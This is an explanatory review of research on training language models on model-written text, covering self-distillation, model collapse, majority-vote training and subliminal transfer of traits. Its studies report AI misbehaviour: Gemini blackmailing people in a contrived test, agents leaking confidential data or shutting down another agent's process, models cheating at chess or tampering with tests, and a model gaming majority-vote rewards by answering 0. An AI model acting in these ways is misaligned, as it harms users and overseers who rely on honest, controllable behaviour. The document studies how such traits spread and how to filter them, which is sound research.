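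De la Fuente and Conmy ran the closest available test of whether a model learns values better from its own text. They taught Qwen3-32B a philosophy centred on impermanence, meant to make it less attached to its own survival. Either Claude Opus or Qwen itself wrote the training answers. The table shows the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and its average rate of misconduct in scenarios that tempted it to cause a death or copy data out without permission.

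| Training text for Qwen3-32B | Science score | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude Opus's answers | 48.0% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus's answers, ignoring the 5% of tokens most surprising to Qwen | 63.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus's answers mixed with Qwen's answers to unrelated questions | 68.7% | 4.0% |

Qwen's own answers preserved more of its ability than Opus's answers did, but instilled the value less strongly. Familiar wording alone doesn't explain this trade-off. Opus may have expressed the philosophy better, and that may have outweighed the less familiar wording.

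The last two rows show that a developer can largely avoid the trade-off. Ignoring a few surprising tokens kept most of the value and recovered much of the lost score, which fits the theory that unfamiliar wording causes some of the damage. The benefit was smaller when training changed all the model's weights. Mixing in Qwen's answers to ordinary questions recovered nearly all of the score, but using Claude Sonnet's answers to the same questions did not. Adding Qwen's answers only after the value training restored the score but erased most of the improvement in conduct.

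The model seemed to lose ability partly because it left some questions unfinished. In one experiment, the model trained on Opus's answers reached a final answer on about 71% of the science questions, compared with 98% before training. But it was also less accurate on the questions it did finish.

In the smaller animal-welfare experiment, different models rewrote the same initial answers. Training on rewrites by the student itself or by a larger Qwen model lowered the student's science score from about 73% to about 67%, whereas rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet lowered it to 60% or less. The less surprising the rewrites were to the student, the less its score fell. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites taught concern for animals more strongly than the larger Qwen model's did. Two other tests of ability didn't show the same advantage for the student's wording, so outside text may lower scores only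 on certain kinds of question.

Only one of these experiments used human writing, and it studied bad character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that training on human-written web documents did not cause this effect, even when the researchers chose documents linked to a misaligned persona inside the model. The effect did appear after training on questions and answers that a model wrote from those documents.

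The experiment changed the format as well as the writer, because the web documents weren't conversations. Question-and-answer pairs based on the selected documents made Gemma 3 misaligned 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents, so the documents' content also mattered. Pairs written by one Gemma model worked about as well on another, so the student did not need its own phrasings. Mistral similarly succeeded in mathematics with corrected attempts by Llama 2.

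No published study appears to have compared training a model on examples of values written by people with training it on examples it wrote itself. A fair comparison would need the same dilemmas, the same decisions and equally good reasons in both sets, and people would need to check that rewriting had not changed the judgment. It would also need to test the model's conduct in unfamiliar situations, because a model can copy either kind of example without learning the value.

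### Two cases for different kinds of text

One argument for using a model's own phrasings is that the model already has some concept of honesty or cruelty. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and tried to predict the changes in many others from how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the changes (correlation 0.05), while similarity between the model's internal activations as it applied the values predicted them much better (0.45). How training on one value changes others thus depends partly on the model's own associations, which someone writing demonstrations can't infer from a definition.

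An answer in the model's own words might engage those concepts more directly, though Liu and colleagues did not vary who wrote the training text. It would also keep the model from learning an expert's writing habits, such as sentence length and favourite expressions, along with the expert's judgment. But existing concepts can bring unwanted associations. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Model-written examples also have patterns of their own, as Google DeepMind's trouble with needless clarification shows.

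The case for human-written examples is strongest when the model lacks the judgment they contain. A model that doesn't detect an ethical problem will not mention it in its samples, and a copy of the model may not detect the omission either. The failure of Anthropic's preference model to select good examples points to this risk. Asking people to choose between two model-written answers doesn't help if neither answer addresses the ethical problem.

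Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, provide evidence for that last concern. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on general-purpose instruction sets, then asked them about contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning quickly set the models' stances. WildChat's answers, which came from GPT-3.5, were neutral on such topics 72.3% of the time and made models more neutral. Alpaca, another model-written set, was meant to teach instruction-following, but its answers were supportive 67% of the time and made models more supportive.

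Later training on human or AI preferences barely changed the models' stances. The preferred and rejected answers in the standard preference sets usually expressed similar values and differed mostly in style. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with opposite stances, DPO could change the stances the models expressed, but it strengthened a stance the model already favoured much more easily than it reversed one. A human exemplar can supply a contrast that ordinary samples lack, and an expert can check a small set of answers more easily than thousands of generated ones.

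Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, an on-policy method, to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. In a discussion of *A list of research directions in character training*, one participant expects on-policy distillation to generalise better but is unsure which approach is better overall. Another worries that on-policy distillation generates unpredictable data.

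### One expert answer, used in three ways

Suppose a care-home nurse asks for advice. A colleague gave a resident's medicine an hour late and wants the nurse to record the scheduled time. An expert in nursing ethics writes: "Don't change it. Whoever gives the next dose will count from that time. Tell your colleague that the true time has to go in, and let her report it first." The untrained model would say that this is a difficult situation, that falsifying records is wrong, and that the nurse should talk to a supervisor. This answer reaches the right decision but leaves out the danger to the resident and the chance to treat the colleague fairly.

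The simplest method is SFT on the expert's answer. The model normally opens with sympathy, so it might give "Don't" a probability of only 0.02 as the first word. If it gives "dose" a probability of 0.1 in the second sentence, SFT pushes the two words up in proportion to 0.98 and 0.9. The blunt opening therefore gets at least as strong a push as the word that carries the medical reason. With many such examples, the model may learn the judgment, the bluntness or both.

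The second method, which SDFT uses, shows the expert's answer only to a teacher copy of the model. The student writes its own reply and reaches the words "First, talk to your". At this point the student gives "supervisor" a probability of 0.6 and "colleague" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Training makes "colleague" more likely, and leaves the sympathetic opening alone if the teacher also gives it a high probability. The point about the next dose is harder to teach this way, because the teacher can favour a word that would begin the explanation but can't guide the rest until the student starts to write it.

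In the third method, the model drafts a reply, compares it with the expert's, and revises it to include what it missed: "That's an awkward thing to be asked, but I'd keep the true time in the record, because the next dose depends on it. You could give your colleague the chance to report the delay before you do." The model then trains by SFT on this revision, which makes both of the expert's points mostly in the model's own words.

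| Use of the expert's answer | Who writes the training text | What the expert can check beforehand | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The expert | The exact training text | The model copies the style and misses the judgment |
| Privileged context | The student, during training | Only the original answer | The teacher misses the point, or the student never reaches it |
| Standard for revision | The model, before training | Every revised answer | The revision softens or drops the point |

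Anthropic's ethical-advice set used a constitution first as context for Claude's initial answer and then as the standard for rewriting it. Claude's answers became SFT data, whereas an SDFT teacher scores a student's tokens. In the final step, a developer could put an expert's answer beside the constitution and ask the expert to mark any revision that lost the point. In the nurse's case, the expert would check that the revision still mentioned the next dose, since a polite and honest reply could easily leave it out.

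## Repeated training on a model's own text

An expert who marks one batch of revisions can catch a point the model dropped. If developers repeat the process, each newly trained model writes the next batch, and a small tendency can grow with every round. Rare answers can disappear, errors that pass the filter can become more common, and answers can drift towards whatever a judge prefers.

### How a minority view disappears

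Suppose a model gives the nurse one of two recommendations. In 20% of its answers it suggests letting the colleague report the delay herself, and in the rest it suggests going straight to a supervisor. In each round, the developer repeatedly samples three answers, keeps the recommendation that at least two of them share, and trains the model to give each recommendation as often as it was kept. If *p* is the minority view's share, its share after the round is

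$$p' = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The advice's share falls from 20% to 10.4%, then to 3.0% and 0.3%, because the advice is less common, not because anyone has judged it to be worse.

If the developer trains on every sample instead, the expected share stays at 20%, because, as shown earlier, unfiltered samples leave a model unchanged on average. But chance can still eliminate the view, because a batch may contain no examples of it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which each generation copies the proportions in the last batch. In that model, the share always ends at 0% or 100%, and a view that starts at 20% disappears in 80% of cases.

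With large samples this takes a long time. If a view occurs λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving *k* rounds is at least 1 − exp(−λ/*k*). A view that occurs 20 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 20 rounds, and one that occurs 20,000 times is almost certain to survive 1,000. A view that occurs only once has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round. Real language models also generalise, so they may still produce a view that was missing from the latest batch.

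### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the danger widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe an early stage of collapse, when a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, when its output barely resembles the original data. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the cycle. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also some errors that the first model would never have made. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

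The models in these experiments generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, instead of plain random sampling. The procedure itself therefore favoured common text.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In an earlier version of the OPT experiment, perplexity on real text rose, fell back, and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse under only some of the eight definitions.

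Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the worst damage comes from throwing away old data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write new stories to help train the next. Test loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

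They also proved a bound for a simple linear model of the loop. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, each generation's data is a shrinking part of the whole, and generation *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*²:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After 100 generations, the error is at most about 1.6 times that of the first generation if new data is added to the old, compared with 100 times if it replaces the old. Keeping the old data also helps when people didn't write the original data, as with TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote.

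A model can lose rare features even when its average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on accumulated images of faces, the output still varied in major features such as gender but no longer included details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic forms of collapse avoidable in practice but treat the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

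In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations, each time starting from the original model and training it on text from the previous generation. They measured how systematically sentence structure matched meaning. Without filtering, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so anyone who had stopped at the third could have mistaken the early rise for lasting improvement.

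*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether repeated training on a model's own text strengthens character traits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each successor from the original model on its predecessor's output. The traits usually faded or held steady. In tests with generated documents, only 12 of 270 runs strengthened a trait by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The rare increases were also fragile. With 24 initial examples, superstitious optimism grew until answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis, but with 26 it almost vanished.

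One explanation, from the theory that Guo and colleagues draw on, is that when every learner in a chain starts with the same expectations, the chain drifts towards them. Restarting from the original model would therefore pull behaviour back to that model's habits. This helps when the added trait is harmful, but it could erase an unusual judgement that people deliberately taught the model.

### When errors pass the filter

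Filtering by final answer let unsound reasoning into Mistral's training data for commonsense questions. When training is repeated, the model trained on these errors generates the next candidates, so it may reproduce them. This risk is greatest when the model also provides the filter, as in majority-vote training. In that method, the model samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and is rewarded for each answer that matches it.

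*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in an idealised version of this training, the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not it is right. With small samples, chance also affects which answer wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a question with two close leading answers and eight samples per step, and the answer that started second won 30% of the time. They then trained three language models on multiple-choice questions. In the runs that lasted 300 steps, one answer reached a probability of 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other answer later overtook it.

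A model can also learn to agree with itself without solving the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 when asked for a wheel's maximum speed. All its samples agreed, so it received the full reward. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among a larger Qwen model's answers rose much faster in training with majority voting than in training with the true answers, but accuracy did not rise with it.

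Majority voting can still improve a model. According to Hwang and colleagues' summary, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains this by arguing that inconsistent errors on different questions in a batch cancel out in the combined update. But a bias that affects many questions in the same way would not cancel. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that this kind of training can raise performance at first and later make it collapse.

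### Drift towards the judge's preferences

A judge can make even a rare answer dominant. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied loops in which users choose their favourite from several outputs and the next model trains on the choices. If *r*(*x*) is the users' reward for output *x*, and they choose from a very large number of candidates, then

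$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

Suppose two answers start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.5. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 1.65, so after ten rounds they are about 148 to 1. Ferbach and colleagues proved that average reward rises towards its maximum while differences in reward among the outputs disappear. Training for *t* rounds gives the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of weight 1/*t*, so each round weakens the penalty for departing from the original model.

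People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated this with an image generator in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cat images became dominant instead.

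Roe and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They used DPO to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's, and each cycle continued from the updated weights. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew stronger in many runs. Restarting each cycle from the original weights mostly prevented this.

A model that judges its own text may favour it for reasons other than its quality. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models rated their own summaries above others that human annotators considered equally good. When fine-tuning changed how well a model recognised its own text, the strength of this preference changed roughly in proportion.

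The size of the bias is uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that earlier measurements did not separate this from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also criticises studies that tested few models or gave each judge a different set of competitors. An answer key can show whether the preference is deserved in mathematics, but no such key exists for moral advice.

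### Self-distillation and the variety of answers

Self-distillation can narrow a model's answers even when every example shown to the teacher is correct. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) studied the form of SDPO in which the teacher is shown one of the student's successful attempts. These attempts most often use the student's usual method, and the teacher gives higher probabilities to answers that resemble the attempt it was shown.

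They derived the best possible student for a teacher that stays fixed at the original model *q*₀. If *c* is the correct answer shown to the teacher and β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original model, that student is

$$q^*(y\mid x) \propto q_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\log\frac{q_0(y\mid x,c)}{q_0(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 75% of the time and with a diagram 25% of the time, that both methods always work, and that seeing an example of either method triples the odds of using it. The odds in favour of algebra start at 3 to 1 and become 9 to 1 after an algebraic example or 1 to 1 after a diagram. With no penalty, the best student averages the logarithms of these two odds, giving the first three times the weight of the second because algebraic examples are three times as common. The result is about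 5.2 to 1, and a second round raises it to about 11 to 1. Ideal reinforcement learning, which rewards both methods equally, would leave the odds at 3 to 1.

The experiments used four sets of science questions. The table shows average accuracy with one attempt per question and the average share of questions solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model and training | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
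| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better with one attempt but gained much less from extra attempts. In a second experiment, a small Qwen model had to find paths through graphs, where the researchers could count the different routes. Self-distillation produced the least variety and failed on a test that needed the harder routes. Varied demonstrations from other trained models did not help.

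SDFT, by contrast, kept its advantage over SFT and the untrained model up to 128 attempts. The two findings are compatible because Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with reinforcement learning. A method can solve more problems than SFT at every number of attempts and still lose variety compared with reinforcement learning. A second possible explanation is that SDFT's demonstrations come from a separate expert, so they may include approaches the student seldom uses, whereas the student's own successes over-represent its habits. The graph experiment casts some doubt on this explanation, but its outside demonstrations came from versions of the same small model.

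### What the remedies can do

Good evidence supports mixing in real data, although most tests reuse an original data set instead of collecting new human work. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, all the classes stayed close to equal when 90% of the images in each batch were real, whichever class the users first preferred. The choice of real images also mattered. The researchers wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. Batches with half real images, spread evenly over all classes, missed this target, but batches with a third real images, chosen to protect those four classes, met it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when some users chose images maliciously.

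Human writing can also guide synthetic text without appearing in the training set. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on machine-written text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The 600-million-parameter version scored 4.7 points below a similar Qwen model on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open-ended ones, though it was trained on far less text. The experiment covered only one round, so it doesn't show what would happen if the models wrote their successors' training data.

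External checks on the text help most when they are accurate. In the arithmetic experiments of *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), training on ten million unchecked examples produced a worse model than the one that wrote them, while using a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score passages for clear and consistent content. Keeping the top-scoring 70% preserved sentence structure, while keeping a random 70% did not. Choosing one output from 1,024 can add up to ten bits of information, as the essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* points out, but that information also reflects the checker's mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that checking brings early gains, but that repeated training eventually converges on the checker's knowledge, including its biases.

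A fixed reference model limits drift, as the restarts did in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, but it also preserves the reference model's imbalances. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses a case in which the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by those of human preference. If the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time but people prefer answer B by 60 to 40, the trained model will still give A about 98.5% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also failed to restore variety in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' simulation of self-distillation, although it did so for GRPO.

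Varying the context makes accidental agreement less likely. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses agreement across original and rephrased versions of a question. Its accuracy stayed stable where that of plain majority voting fell sharply, but the method can still miss errors the model makes under both phrasings. *It's All Training* reports that rotating the instructions given to one large model produced a narrow range of questions. Randomly choosing features such as question type, difficulty and the kind of user asking produced more variety.

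### Moral views without an answer key

In the nurse's case, both recommendations may be defensible. The model would get full marks on a test that accepts either one, before training and after three rounds of majority selection, even though one recommendation has almost disappeared by then. Measuring the variety in its wording would not reveal the loss either. On the science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation left more variety in individual token choices than GRPO did, even though extra attempts solved fewer new problems.

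Minority views may be especially likely to disappear. *Position* (2026), a paper on low-resource communities, argues that marginalised viewpoints often already have low probability in a model, so they would be among the first to be lost. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, standard preference training can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), models trained repeatedly on generated political tweets kept writing about politics but drifted from strong partisanship towards neutrality.

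| Step in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most common answer removes less common ones | Majority-vote training on multiple-choice questions | Demonstrated |
| Repeated selection by a judge narrows the output | Proofs, simulated users, and DPO on a small language model | Demonstrated in simplified settings |
| Variety can fall while the usual score holds up | Science questions answered once and 16 times | Demonstrated outside ethics |
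| Repeated training can weaken strong political views | Generated tweets | Demonstrated for one kind of text |
| A minority moral view disappears from a model's advice | No direct test | Inferred |
| Developers fail to notice the loss | No direct test | Inferred |

In Roe and colleagues' experiments, repeated training often failed to strengthen a trait, and some traits faded, which is a reason for caution about the inferred steps. The danger also depends on repetition. The ethical advice that Anthropic used and ThinkSafe's refusals came from one pass of generation and filtering, which can introduce a bias but has no later rounds to amplify it.

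Developers could test the inferred steps by sampling many answers to each dilemma after every round and counting the recommendations and reasons. People would still have to decide which views to protect among those that are becoming rarer, since some will be mistaken.

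## Traits that production models inherit from model-written data

Commercial developers also train new models on text from earlier ones, on a much larger scale than in these experiments. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both investigated which traits their production models inherit this way.

### Gemini after pretraining and SFT

A production model goes through several training stages, which makes it hard to tell where a trait came from. Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and SFT on Gemini's own training mixture. The production versions had also been through further stages such as RL.

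The two versions of each model scored much the same on tests of harmful answers, over-refusal, choices in ethical dilemmas, and cheating on a programming task that timed the model's code. The researchers also compared the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users, but warn that many of the problems their automated graders flagged there were probably false alarms.

The team had not expected this result. They don't claim that it holds for other companies' models, and they note that future versions of Gemini may differ. In the comments, one reader asked how much of the effect came from pretraining and how much from SFT, which the comparison doesn't show. Another suggested that Gemini's safety RL might be weak, in which case a developer with stronger safety RL could get a different result.

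RL can still shape SFT data indirectly, because the models that write the data have often been through RL. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, this reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, the habit also spread to answers written without that personality.

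OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers become SFT data, which makes the model more likely to repeat the habit. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of SFT from the direct effect of RL, so it is unclear how much SFT added.

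### Swapping the teacher's answers

Google DeepMind found that removing an unwanted trait from a model by deleting the SFT examples that show it often works poorly. A follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated why by studying three traits of Gemini. It sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, it blackmailed people in a highly contrived test, and it expressed negative emotion when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.

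In one experiment, the base model of Gemini 3 Flash was trained several times on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model. Only the answers changed between runs. One set of answers was Olmo's original data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.

The blackmail and the doubt about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the other models did. Negative emotion fell whichever model wrote them. That emotion may depend on the prompts in Gemini's usual training mixture or on Gemini's answers to those prompts, but the researchers did not investigate further.

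Next, they combined answers from Gemini and from Olmo's original data. For the date trait, they singled out the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they used the 540 prompts where either answer involved roleplay. The pattern was the same for both traits:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
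| Olmo's | Gemini's | Largely absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | Largely absent |

Replacing Gemini's answers to 5–10% of the prompts removed a trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A replacement answer shows the model what to do instead. After a deletion, the model's behavior on such prompts depends on how it generalizes from the more than 9,000 remaining answers, all by Gemini. Those answers may contain traces of the trait too mild for a filter to catch. Alternatively, the model may generalize from them to the kind of assistant that would write them, including that assistant's other habits. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

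The blackmail results were noisier than the date results, and almost every change to the data affected them. Using Gemini's answers to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused was enough to increase blackmail. The researchers chose most of the groups of prompts by guesswork. They published the work as an informal update on one model family, and outsiders can't repeat it without access to Gemini's base model.

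Filtering also failed in an independent experiment with a teacher and student from different companies. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the records, and some contained harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process.

| Training records for Llama 3.3 70B | Rate of leaking confidential information |
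|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| With harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Written as harmless from the start by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Written as harmless from the start by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. More than half of the increase also appeared with records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start, so harmful intent in the original records can explain only part of it. Dixit tested one student model, with one prompt per scenario.

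A filter that catches most bad examples may still miss too many. *Countdown-Code*, a study of models that can either solve a puzzle or tamper with its automatic test, found that cheating in 1% of the SFT examples was enough to teach models to cheat. The cheating resurfaced during later RL.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. A student trained on the numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. This worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

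The explanation that Cloud and colleagues proposed depends on the shared starting point. In a simplified version, both models start with weights θ₀, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

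$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

where η is the step size. The student's step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, and it usually points partly towards it, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even with the same start, the result doesn't show how much of the trait will transfer.

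In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and a student trained on numbers that model writes learns a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between them.

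A model's wording can also pass on a trait when the meaning stays fixed. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and kept only the paraphrases that another model judged faithful. A fresh copy trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the gap was still 18.1 points. The effect was weaker for other animals and not statistically significant for owls.

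A model that rewrites an expert's answer in its own words can therefore add a trait that a check of the content would miss. In this experiment, however, the rewriting model had an instruction that the student never saw. A student that rewrites the answer without such an instruction has no extra trait to pass on, although its rewrite may preserve faults the student already has.

### Whether subliminal learning explains the Gemini results

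Google DeepMind thinks the transfer of traits doesn't depend on shared starting weights, mainly because traits passed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash, which have different starting weights. The student models' scores broadly followed those of their teachers, but the students doubted the date less often and blackmailed more often.

Later research weakens the argument about starting weights by showing that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted a transfer as clear if the student preferred the animal more strongly than any student in a control group. When both models had the same base, clear transfer occurred in 97% of runs, and the median gain in these runs was 35.3 points. When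 the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, clear transfer occurred in 19% of runs, with a median gain of only 0.8 points.

The Gemini answers also differ from number sequences in containing ordinary language. An answer that doubts a date or shows a taste for roleplay could teach that trait through its meaning. The swaps support this explanation, because the prompts that mattered most were related to the traits. But the traits also survived when the researchers deleted those prompts, so the remaining answers must have carried them somehow, and subliminal learning could still have contributed.

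### Efficient teaching and unwanted traits

When teacher and student models are similar, the student can pick up useful skills from the teacher's outputs as well as unwanted traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. Training on what remained raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, training on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess raised a student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9% to 58.3%.

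Letting the student write the training text doesn't prevent this kind of transfer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give bad answers on one kind of question and used them as teachers. The student was the original model, which gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before it trained on ordinary, harmless prompts.

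| Training method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's filtered answers | 57.6% |
| On-policy distillation on the student's own answers | 67.2% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its filtered answers | 71.5% |

In on-policy distillation, the student never saw the teacher's text, so the teacher's scores must have carried the trait. Removing the student's own misaligned answers before each update didn't help prevent this. The choice of prompts mattered, since on-policy distillation on mathematics problems produced a rate of only 24.5%. The method can also spread good behaviour. When Askin and colleagues paired misaligned students with an aligned teacher, the students returned almost to normal.

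Measures that keep a student close to its starting point can help it retain older abilities, but they may also strengthen hidden transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student that could change all its weights named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one restricted to the smallest LoRA adapter. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the transfer. They did not test whether on-policy sampling, which keeps a model close to its starting point in a different way, has the same effect.

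Feng and colleagues also correct an earlier claim. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reported no transfer when all the weights were trained. Feng and colleagues did find transfer in that setting, but only with far more data. Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the effect can be fragile, remains important. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its prompt began with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt had no standing instructions.

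For production models, the trade-off between efficient teaching and unwanted traits is still partly conjecture. The teacher in the Gemini experiment was a related model, not the student, and the researchers didn't measure whether its answers taught any skill better than the other answers did. Students also moved towards the scores of Kimi and GLM when those models wrote the answers, so inheritance wasn't limited to closely related models. None of the answers came from people, whose writing could also pass on habits.

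*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and prevents subliminal learning without reducing performance on the intended task. Using a model only as a judge does not fully prevent the transfer of traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that they can pass through the judge's scores, though only in some settings. A simpler precaution, suggested by the Gemini results, is to test the teacher for unwanted traits before it writes any data. If the teacher has one, answers from a model without that trait can replace the teacher's on the prompts that matter most.
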